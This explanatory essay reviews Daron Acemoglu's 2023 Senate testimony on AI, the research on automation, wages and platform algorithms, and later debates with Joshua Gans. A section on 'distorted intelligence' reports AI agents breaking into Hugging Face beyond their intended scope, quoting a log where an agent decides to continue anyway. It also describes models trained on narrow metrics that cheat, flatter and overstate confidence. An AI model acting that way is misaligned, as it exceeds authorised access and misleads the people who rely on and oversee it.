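# Daron Acemoglu's Senate testimony on AI, November 2023

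## The hearing and the argument Acemoglu made

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how technology and political institutions affect growth and inequality. On November 8, 2023, he testified on artificial intelligence (AI) before the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. ChatGPT had been public for just under a year, and Congress was still working out what to do about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code. Acemoglu told the senators that AI could develop in several directions, and that the industry was not heading in the one that would help workers and citizens. He shared the Nobel prize in economics the following year and has continued to make the argument, with some revisions, into the autumn of 2026.

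### The hearing

Elkind reported in *Senate committee plans series of hearings on AI threats, opportunities* (2023) that the committee's chairman, Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, wanted a series of hearings to inform his colleagues about AI. A March session covered the technology's promise and risks, and a May session covered its use in government. The September session, later printed as *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), covered how federal agencies buy AI. Peters chose a broader title for the November hearing, "The Philosophy of AI: Learning from History, Shaping Our Future". In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023), he argued that piecemeal laws and technical fixes would not be enough without examining history, democracy and values.

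Two other academics testified, and nobody spoke for the AI industry. Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, argued that the law must govern AI before AI begins to govern the law. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out that the United States had made steamboats, aircraft and medicines safer through regulation, and said it now lacked political will.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*, makes his case over 18 pages, with footnotes and a closing list of policy proposals. At the hearing, he read a five-minute statement and ran out of time before reaching the proposals, so they came up only in answer to senators' questions. In writing, he doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or surpass people in all mental tasks, was feasible within several decades, but he was blunter in person and called the emphasis on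 it a chimera.

Senators could submit further questions until November 23. The committee's hearing page, *The Philosophy of AI* (2023), offers the witnesses' testimony but lists no printed record or written answers. The fullest account of the discussion is therefore *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023), a news report with a lightly edited transcript on the website Tech Policy Press. In the transcript, an answer Hu gave about the rule of law appears under Acemoglu's name. The news report calls Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, the committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member), but the committee's witness list shows that Rand Paul held that position. Johnson had only stood in for Paul at the March session, according to that session's printed record, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

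### A pro-human direction

Acemoglu traced the dangers of AI to three social changes. New technologies can widen inequality, which creates political tension. Digital tools change who controls information and how they can use it to manipulate others. Technologies also affect norms and aspirations, so people whom machines sideline at work may also withdraw from public life. He treated these as one problem because he believed that unequal societies lose faith in democracy, and that democracies without that faith cope badly with shocks. This reasoning connected an argument largely about labor markets to the concerns of a homeland security committee. He cited studies of wages and elections on the economic risk, but called the evidence that generative AI will amplify manipulation inconclusive and conceded that there was little evidence on norms.

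Acemoglu called the better course "pro-human". Pro-worker AI makes workers' skills more valuable. Pro-citizen AI informs people and helps them take part in politics without manipulating them. His example was Taiwan, where the government has used digital tools to gather citizens' views on policy. The opposite course consists of surveillance, manipulation and automation, meaning the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to do. He did not object to automation itself, but he thought digital technology had brought too much of it and too few new tasks for people, meaning work that did not exist until a technology created the need for it.

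Acemoglu argued that AI could do better than conventional programs, which follow instructions written in advance and so suit routine work. AI systems can learn and can tackle problems that are not routine, and firms can use that flexibility either to automate more or to help people make better decisions. Because computers have already taken over many routine tasks, he reasoned, a large share of today's jobs depends on solving problems. People in those jobs often lack the relevant piece of information, and generative AI is good at finding it in a vast body of knowledge.

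Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Acemoglu to explain this in concrete terms for electricians. Acemoglu described a semi-skilled electrician who cannot diagnose an unusual fault and has to leave, do some research and perhaps send for an expert. An AI tool could draw on the experience of many electricians with similar faults and recommend a solution on the spot. Electricians of middling skill would gain the most, and the very best would gain little because they could solve the problem anyway. The tool would therefore narrow differences in pay. He also imagined software for schools that detects, during the lesson, which pupils are stuck and on what material. The teacher would then take two or three of them aside and present it differently. Few teachers can do this systematically now, so it would count as a new task, and schools would need more teachers to do it.

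Blumenthal also brought up hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, and cited reported rates of 3% to 27%. Acemoglu agreed that nobody could yet rely on ChatGPT for an electrician's work, but he thought the remedy was "very easy". He said companies had trained their models on Reddit, Twitter and the rest of the internet because they wanted the models to sound human, and could train them on reliable information instead.

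This argument assumes that people can choose the direction of technology, meaning which of its possible uses they develop. In his written testimony, Acemoglu acknowledges that computers may have mostly automated work because that is what they do best, but he gives two reasons for doubting it. Firms have used computers in more worker-friendly ways in countries where incentives and institutions encouraged them to, and the productivity gains from digital technology have been disappointing, which may mean that firms automated too much. The comparison between countries is better evidence, since weak productivity growth has many possible causes.

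Acemoglu also appealed to an older tradition in computing, which he calls "machine usefulness". The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described related ideas as early as 1949, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart put them into practice with inventions such as the computer mouse and hypertext. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), which Acemoglu wrote with Danielle Allen, Kate Crawford and others, adds the personal computer, the internet and Wikipedia to the list of technologies that extend human abilities and cooperation. These examples show that engineers can set out to build tools for people and succeed. They are less helpful as evidence about wages, because personal computers spread through American offices from the 1980s, the period when Acemoglu says shared prosperity broke down.

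### Why the market would not correct itself

In his written testimony, Acemoglu addressed whether AI was on course to become pro-human and wrote, "I believe the answer is no." He gave three causes. First, many US corporations focus on cutting costs, because of competition or short-term performance targets, and neglect what their employees could contribute in the long run. Second, the largest technology companies make their money from automation tools or from advertising based on personal data, and the rest of the industry follows their business models. Third, AI developers measure progress by how closely machines approach human performance, and so overlook how useful the machines are to people.

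When he spoke, he gave the most weight to the last of these causes. He told Peters that if the aim is an intelligent, autonomous machine, then it should take over many human tasks, human judgment matters less, and people need not control the machine closely. He added that companies fund the leading AI scientists in universities, which spreads the same priorities through academia. Cost-cutting is the least distinctive of the three causes, because firms also wanted to save money in the 1950s and 1960s, when by his account new technology served workers well. His July 2026 essay on AI and work omits it from the list of causes, at least as summarized in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). That list keeps the business models and the fixation on AGI, and adds the difficulty of entering concentrated markets for new companies and technology leaders' low opinion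 of human skills.

Peters put the opposite view to the witnesses, that "unfettered technological innovation" will solve our problems and make everyone better off. Adkins noted that this resembled a manifesto the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had recently published. "I completely disagree," Acemoglu replied. He said that profit only sometimes coincides with the social good. But he conceded that he knew of no evidence that humans had invented anything better than the market process for innovation. He objected to the direction innovation takes when markets alone guide it, and wanted democratic input and government expertise to help set the agenda, as the US government had done for antibiotics, computers and the internet. Hu and Vallor also rejected the laissez-faire view, so no one at the hearing defended it.

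Johnson raised a different worry, recalling President Eisenhower's warning about a "scientific and technological elite". He said that a system which learns, and may become self-aware, is nothing like a vehicle that government can inspect, and he doubted that "this dysfunctional place", meaning Congress, would find the right answers. Acemoglu accepted that AI is much harder to regulate than earlier technologies. He blamed this partly on the technology and partly on a fascination with AGI that leads people to think they cannot control events.

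Acemoglu took up the remaining problem, the dysfunction of Congress, in a series of questions on AI that he posted on Twitter in October 2026. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints them with replies by the economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu wrote that societies can overcome polarization, that big decisions sometimes bring them together, and that democratic institutions should direct anything as important as AI. His argument gives a good reason to want Congress to act, but little evidence that it is able to.

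### The dispute over AGI

In his written testimony, Acemoglu sets aside whether AGI is feasible, arguing that pursuing it distracts from better uses of AI either way. But feasibility matters to his argument, because if machines came to match people in every mental task, there would be much less for them to complement, and the economic case for pro-worker AI would be much weaker. Fortune (2026) quoted him in June making a related point, that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI".

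AI has improved greatly since the hearing. As of December 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The progress extends to economics, Acemoglu's own field. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about 35, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. This is his own judgment, offered with almost no data, and many of his friends and former colleagues disliked it. He also distinguishes between reproducing past work and deciding what work to do next.

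No existing system can do all mental tasks, as the testimony's definition of AGI requires, so events have not refuted Acemoglu's forecast. But they have made it look much less reliable, and basing policy on it would be unwise. His view, as Fortune summarized it in June, is that AI is not yet great at hard tasks, but that is not true of mathematics or programming.

His argument is stronger when he writes about how slowly organizations absorb technology. In the July essay that Huxiu translated, he expects AI to entirely replace less than 5% of work within ten years. His cautionary example is the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for two decades. His forecast is about adoption, so it could prove right even if AI capabilities keep growing quickly.

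Others have objected to the idea that AGI is a distraction. In an earlier article, Acemoglu listed harms that AI was already causing and concluded that people should stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that nobody would dismiss future famines from climate change just because it is already causing hurricanes. The criticism is fair, and Acemoglu's view has moved closer to it. He now writes that preventing rogue superintelligence and aligning AI with society's interests both matter but call for different responses.

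### Distorted intelligence

That acknowledgment comes from a September 2026 article in which Acemoglu responded to a run of security breaches. In the best known, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several industry leaders then called for AI development to slow down, fearing systems that are both very powerful and at odds with human aims. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) attributes the problem to a "distorted intelligence" produced by the models' training, rather than to the models being too advanced.

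The argument starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding behavior that scores well. Laboratories score what they can count, such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results. These are imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and a model can raise its score by cheating, flattering the user or sounding confident when it is wrong. Acemoglu's next step is more speculative. Laboratories adjust the whole underlying model for each new skill rather than build separate applications for law, coding or mathematics. Each adjustment may fit the model too closely to its latest target and distort its behavior elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee.

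He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. In the Norwegian version, Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), he writes that people usually interpret it instead as a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel. He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains.

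The evidence fits the claim that AI pursues targets at any cost better than the claim that training for one skill damages others. In one log from the Hugging Face incident, a note that the break-in was outside the intended scope is followed by "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That looks very much like the pursuit of a target at any cost. It does not show damage to other skills, and Acemoglu himself says that it is impossible to know for sure. AI's abilities have also spread steadily across many fields, which counts somewhat against his picture of a brittle house of cards. His explanation of unreliable answers has changed too. In 2023 he blamed the text that companies fed to their models and expected better text to solve the problem. He now attributes overconfident errors to the way companies reward the models, which is harder to fix.

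Gans agreed with part of this. He wrote that people always choose the objective an AI system learns to pursue, so the preferences of a few laboratory employees end up affecting everyone, sometimes without anyone noticing. But he rejected the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a system can be both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment illustrates this with a very capable machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Gans is right, because a badly aimed system does more damage the more capable it is, as Acemoglu's own image of a car with a powerful engine suggests.

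Acemoglu and Gans differ most over the remedy. Gans argued that confining AI to safe domains would hold back discovery and leave experiments to a few, and that under such a rule most people would never have come across AI. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, much as societies have learned to live with flawed human beings. He acknowledged an interest, since his own AI startup would probably violate strict limits. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because societies also restrain people in advance, for example by licensing surgeons and pilots. Waiting for harms to appear also works only if they are small enough to repair. Gans's point about experiments is harder for Acemoglu to answer, because Acemoglu told the Senate that markets are the best process humans have found for producing innovation. Somebody has to discover which tools help an electrician or a teacher, and narrow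 limits on use could shut out the small firms most likely to try.

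## Whether automation widened inequality and whether AI will

Acemoglu's warning about AI and work draws on his account of how earlier machines affected American wages. Inequality has surged since 1980, and real earnings have fallen for men with a high-school education or less. He told the senators that automation was the most important cause, ahead of offshoring and Chinese imports, and that early uses of AI were following the same pattern. Few economists deny that automation played a part, but they disagree about how large that part was and whether AI will hurt the same people.

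### How workers can lose when output grows

Acemoglu and his regular co-author Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, treat production as a list of tasks. Firms assign each task to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. When a firm automates a task, the income from it passes from workers to the owners of the machines and software. Automation also lowers costs, so output grows and firms need more of the work that people still do. Workers lose overall if they gain less income from this extra demand than they lose to the owners.

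Suppose, for illustration, that production takes ten tasks and each earns an equal share of output. Workers do seven of them and output is 100, so they earn 70. Firms then automate two of those seven tasks. Output rises to 110, but workers now do only five of the ten tasks and earn 55. Output would have had to reach 140 for them to keep earning 70. If technology also creates two new tasks for workers and output rises to 120, they do seven of twelve tasks and earn 70 again, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 58%.

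In Acemoglu's historical cases, new tasks kept pace with automation. Henry Ford's factories used electrical machinery to automate some manual and craft work, but they also needed blue-collar workers for new technical jobs and many more people in design, planning, inspection and accounting. He argued that in the three decades after the Second World War, automation was rapid across the economy and wages still rose for most groups because new tasks arrived just as quickly.

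An MIT News article, republished by SciTechDaily and Robohub, gives Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that, in industries adopting automation, machines displaced 17% of jobs between 1947 and 1987 while new opportunities added 19%. Between 1987 and 2016, the figures were 16% and 10%. By this estimate, the change came from a smaller supply of new tasks rather than faster automation. Acemoglu added in the article that the new tasks went increasingly to high-skill workers. "Automation caused inequality" is therefore a loose summary of his view, because the lack of new tasks matters as much.

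### Robots and wages

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones (local labor markets) between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and data on robots in 19 industries. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed zones did not have different trends in employment and wages before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the losses.

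According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs locally but only 3.3 nationally, because cheaper goods helped other industries and regions. MIT Sloan put the total at about 400,000 jobs. The loss was small nationally but serious around Detroit, since carmakers used 38% of the robots.

Studies of other countries have found less harm. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, examined 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but service jobs grew enough to offset the loss. German manufacturers largely kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones.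 Between 1993 and 2007, European firms installed 1.6 robots per thousand workers and American firms installed one, yet inequality rose unusually fast in the United States. Robots alone therefore cannot explain the American increase, and national institutions probably affect who is harmed by automation.

The larger claims in the testimony come from a second study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age and ethnicity. They measured how much routine work each group had done in industries that automated quickly, and compared this with the change in the group's wages between 1980 and 2016. Almost all the groups that had specialized in such work fell behind in wages.

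Acemoglu testified that automation explained "more than half, and perhaps as much as three quarters" of the rise in wage inequality. The published abstract gives a range of 50% to 70%, and the full model, which allows for displaced workers competing for other people's jobs, gives 50%. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) later revised the total to 52%. These estimates just about support "more than half" but not "three quarters". They also cover only inequality between groups, such as older high-school graduates and younger college graduates. The 2025 paper finds that automation reduced inequality within the groups it affected most, so the testimony was wrong to apply the estimate to wage inequality as a whole.

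Acemoglu also cited the 2022 study for the claim that automation explains 80% of the rise in the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn. The abstract and conclusion of the 2025 paper give no new figure for this. The 80% figure may well still hold, because the estimate of automation's total effect has barely changed, but the 80% comes from a model that its creators have since replaced.

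Acemoglu and Restrepo replaced their earlier analysis because it assumed perfectly competitive labor markets. But some workers earn a premium over what they could get elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or a licensing rule. Firms gain most by automating those jobs, even when the machines are hardly more efficient. They estimate that automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. Lost premiums account for 10 of the 52 percentage points, and lower demand for the workers' labor accounts for the other 42.

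The new model shows how automation can change wages greatly while doing little for the economy. Before any knock-on effects, a group's wage changes by roughly twice the difference between the output growth from automation and the share of the group's tasks that firms automate. Automation raised output by 14.4% over the period, so the wage of a group that lost no tasks rose by almost 29%. If a group lost a fifth of its tasks, for example, its wage would have fallen by about 11%. Much of the extra output went into buying the machines. Cost savings raised productivity by only 3% in 36 years, and the loss of well-paid jobs in which workers had been highly productive offset 60% to 90% of that.

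### Other explanations for inequality

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz put more weight on schooling. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), they argue that demand for educated workers grew fairly steadily through the twentieth century, and that the college premium rose after 1980 largely because the supply of graduates stopped keeping pace. This explanation does not require any change in automation. It explains less well why the real wages of many less educated men fell, which the task model predicts. The 2025 estimates imply an 8% fall for men without a degree, compared with an actual fall of 6.5%.

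Others blame weaker institutions. John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux found in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages* (1996) that shrinking unions and a falling real minimum wage explained much of the rise in inequality in the 1980s. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that their results hold when they control for minimum wages. The effect of unions is harder to separate from that of automation, because a firm may automate in response to high union pay and may find this easier once the union is weak. The 2025 model also treats the premium attached to each job as fixed, so it cannot show what happens when employers pay less for the same work, and the 52% estimate is less precise than it looks.

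Automation does not always lower pay either. MIT Sloan described research by David Autor, also at MIT, and Neil Thompson on bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of these workers' tasks and the number of workers fell by a third, but their real hourly wages rose by almost 40%. Software had removed the simpler parts of the job, and fewer people could do what remained. The number of tasks AI could do in a job is therefore a poor guide to whether its workers will lose out.

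### Early evidence on AI

Acemoglu cited three studies to show that generative AI could make workers more productive. The one closest to his example of an electrician is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which agents could ignore. Among 5,179 agents, problems solved per hour rose by 14% on average. The gain was 34% for novices and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

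That is good evidence about output, but it doesn't show what happens to pay or hiring. A company whose agents each solve more problems can serve more customers, or it can employ fewer agents. Acemoglu relied on a 2022 study of online job advertisements, which he wrote with Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo, as evidence that firms were choosing to employ fewer people. It found that workplaces with tasks that suited AI adopted it fastest in the late 2010s and reduced hiring for non-AI jobs at the same time. He did not tell the senators that the same study found no detectable effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations and industries. The study also ended before ChatGPT was released, so it provides little evidence about generative AI.

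Researchers had better data by 2025. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate work and absent where they mostly use it for help, as expected under Acemoglu's theory. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain some of the decline, although the economists tried to rule out firm-specific causes.

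Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a less worrying conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1%. Both results could be right if firms keep their staff and hire fewer beginners, as German manufacturers did when they adopted robots. Both studies also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far more of a junior programmer's job.

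These findings bear on an exchange with Senator Johnson, who thought AI most threatened college graduates because machines could learn their work so quickly. Acemoglu was "not actually sure". In Adkins's transcript, he replies that technologies supposed to replace white-collar workers usually end up replacing lower-paid ones, such as IT security staff, while managers protect their own jobs. Those who lose their jobs then compete for lower-level jobs, so that "the burden, again, falls on lower educated workers".

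So far Johnson has the better of the argument about who is hit first, at least where young programmers are concerned. Acemoglu was right that senior people would be safer. His point about competition further down is plausible but untested, because the payroll study does not show what the missing recruits did instead. His own later estimates suggest that he overstated it. In the 2025 model, the workers whose tasks firms automate bear about 40% of the loss themselves, and the rest spreads to others. If AI mainly automates graduates' work, graduates will bear a good part of the cost. He seems to have moved in this direction. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, think it likely that AI will automate core roles in coding, marketing, translation and medical diagnosis. (This Johnson is the economist Simon Johnson, not the senator.)

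### The electrician, the teacher and the meaning of "pro-worker"

The 2026 paper returns to the tools for electricians and teachers discussed at the hearing. Acemoglu had responded there to Senator Blumenthal's worry about false answers by proposing better training data. The paper gives a stronger reply, that a tool that replaces people has to be almost flawless, whereas one that assists them only has to be useful, as a stethoscope is to a doctor.

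This works if the user can recognize bad advice. Acemoglu told Senator Josh Hawley that doctors often do not know how to evaluate AI recommendations and may give them too much weight. An electrician who needs help because he cannot diagnose the fault is in a similar position. The argument also weakens as AI improves, since a more reliable assistant is also better able to replace the worker.

The paper defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Acemoglu and colleagues then sort technologies into five types, mostly with examples from electrical work:

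| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Cable-installing robot | Falls | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics | Rises | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Ambiguous |

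Faster tools may help or hurt workers because extra output can push down the price of their work. An expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do what once needed an expert. For example, a medical technician can use an oximeter to measure blood oxygen in seconds. Previously, someone had to draw the blood, a laboratory had to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the others may lose unless they can move to harder work.

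The electrician's tool fits this last type best, since electricians of middling skill would gain most from it. The 2026 paper describes a real version made by Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company. Workers enter pictures of faulty hardware, and the tool compares them with a database of past problems and suggests what to try. Engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. The three economists expect the tool to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no wage data. They also concede that it may increase competition between experienced and inexperienced technicians.

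They still present it as pro-worker because electricians can take on harder assignments, which they count as new tasks. Elsewhere in the paper they apply a stricter standard that distinguishes work that is new to the world from work that is new only to the person doing it, and they call a very similar tool for aircraft mechanics "a mixed bag". The electrician's tool is also mixed by that standard.

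In their account, ride-hailing apps hurt drivers' relative pay by removing the need to know the streets. Employment of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Electricians have more protection because they still need training and often a license.

There is a stronger case that the teacher's tool would create new tasks. In the 2026 version, it uses short quizzes and classroom information to suggest how to group pupils and what to teach each group. Teachers would need new expertise to use it and to teach more flexibly. But the three economists are more cautious about demand for teachers than Acemoglu was at the hearing, writing only that schools "might ultimately want to hire more".

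Gans, the economist who debated Acemoglu in October, found the whole definition annoying. In a post about the paper, he argues that it contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads it to more workers will tend to make it less valuable. Universal schooling did this to literacy, ending the advantage of people who had earned a good living from it, but nobody calls schooling anti-worker. He adds that the teacher's tool might enable more people to teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling too.

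The definition is not strictly contradictory, because demand for a skill can grow faster than supply. More people can install fiber optic cable than in 1980, yet the skill is worth more because there was little demand for it then. But Gans has found a conflict between two of Acemoglu's aims. In 2023 Acemoglu wanted AI to narrow differences in pay, which levelling tools can do. His 2026 definition favors tools that raise the value of expertise, and some of those would mainly benefit people who are already well paid. If the goal is less inequality, a tool that reduces the premium top electricians earn may be worth having even though it doesn't meet the definition.

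### How much work AI will automate

Acemoglu expects all these effects to be modest for now. Fortune reported his June 2026 estimate that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, adding 1% or 1.5% to GDP. He expects productivity to rise by about 0.55% over ten years.

His worries about inequality are consistent with low figures like these. He and Restrepo argue that automation since 1980 also did little for productivity but still transformed the wage structure. The effect on wages depends on how heavily the automated tasks fall on particular groups.

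The estimate comes from his paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which originally put it at 4.6%, as Fast Company Middle East's *Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is solving the wrong problems* noted. He multiplied the roughly 20% of tasks that research suggested AI could affect by 23%, the share that another study had found worth automating at current costs. He then took the likely savings from two of the three productivity studies he had cited to the Senate. Savings of about 14% on 4.6% of tasks come to roughly 0.66%, which he reduced further because later tasks would be harder for AI to learn.

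The Economist has pointed out that Acemoglu's 5% estimate relies partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable, according to The world this wiki's *Daron Acemoglu*, a set of AI-written notes on the magazine's coverage. The criticism is sound. The 20% reflects what researchers in 2023 thought language models could do, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Acemoglu multiplies the two, so errors compound. If both were twice as high today, firms would automate about 18% of tasks, four times his figure. Slow adoption could still keep the total low for years, but that would not justify keeping the old inputs.

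## Who controls information, data and AI

Acemoglu argued in his written testimony that the survival of any regime depends on what its people believe, and therefore on who controls the information that reaches them. A few companies and governments already knew more about people than anyone had before, and he expected AI to help them exploit that knowledge. This political warning does not depend on how many jobs AI automates.

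### Lessons from older media

His oldest case is the Qin dynasty, which imposed harsh central rule on China in the third century BC. It burned books and reportedly executed people who could rewrite them. In Europe, the printing press broke the hold of religious and political elites on information, which mattered for the Reformation and later for the English Civil War and the French Revolution. But people in power used the press too, including Napoleon and Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell. These cases show that rulers care about information, but they are weaker evidence that controlling it keeps a ruler in power, since the Qin dynasty fell about seven years after the burnings.

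Acemoglu also argued that print and radio helped extremists threaten democracies between the wars, citing the American broadcaster Father Coughlin and the Nazi Party. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues (2015) found that access to radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled broadcasting, but that the effect reversed within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor. This supports Acemoglu's general claim better than his own example does, because the technology stayed the same and only its controller changed.

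### How advertising rewards provocation

Most digital platforms collect personal data and use it to sell targeted ads. They earn more when users visit often and pay close attention, so they build algorithms that keep people engaged, and provocative or emotional material does this well. In Acemoglu's account, teenagers see posts that play on envy and insecurity, while people who follow politics see extremism and sensationalism.

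Platforms also influence who sees political ads. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Mislove (2019) ran political ads on Facebook and measured how the company delivered them to different groups. Advertisers who target a broad audience may leave even more of the choice of who sees their ads to the platform.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked what Congress could do about AI's contribution to extremism. According to Adkins's transcript, Acemoglu answered that nobody can stop people from using digital tools to spread falsehoods, as they once used print and radio. But he said platforms actively promote misinformation as well as display it, and that "promoting is a choice" that follows from their business model.

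He defended a similar distinction in July 2026 against the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Acemoglu called himself a free speech absolutist who wants to regulate what companies do with other people's speech. Cowen objected that liberals defend a free press even though publishers spread Marx and Lenin for decades, with worse results than social media. Acemoglu replied that societies had learned to live with books, but an algorithm can find one person's weakness and exploit it. He would prefer feeds that show posts from friends and from outlets the user has chosen, in chronological order.

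There is good evidence that algorithms favor provocative material. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked with the ones users would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm favored angry posts and attacks on political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

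It is harder to show that these feeds change people's politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues tested almost exactly the change Acemoglu proposed to Cowen. Working with Meta, they gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as Acemoglu's account of the business model predicts. But they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their polarization did not measurably change.

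Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski, Chenyan Jia and colleagues reordered people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. When they moved hostile and antidemocratic posts down, participants' feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Moving such posts up had the opposite effect.

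Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* that switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on some issues to the right. Switching it off did not move them back, apparently because people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced. This may help explain the Facebook result, since that experiment could only switch off an algorithm people had already used for years. Neither change on X measurably affected hostility between the parties. There is good evidence for Acemoglu's claim that the business model promotes provocation, but not yet for his claim that it has polarized politics.

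### Persuasion by AI

In 2023, Acemoglu expected generative AI to make platforms better at manipulation, partly by identifying each person's vulnerabilities, although he considered the evidence inconclusive. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Conversations with the models changed political opinions, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to supply plenty of facts and evidence mattered more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Acemoglu seems to have been right about the danger, though so far personal data seems to matter less than he expected.

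Chatbots can have large effects on voters by the standards of political campaigns. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Benjamin Lewis and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. It moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television ad. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most voters may never do so.

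The same ability can serve what Acemoglu calls pro-citizen ends. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) reports that when people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it, their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Much therefore depends on who instructs the model, which is Acemoglu's main point.

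### Open models and concentrated computing power

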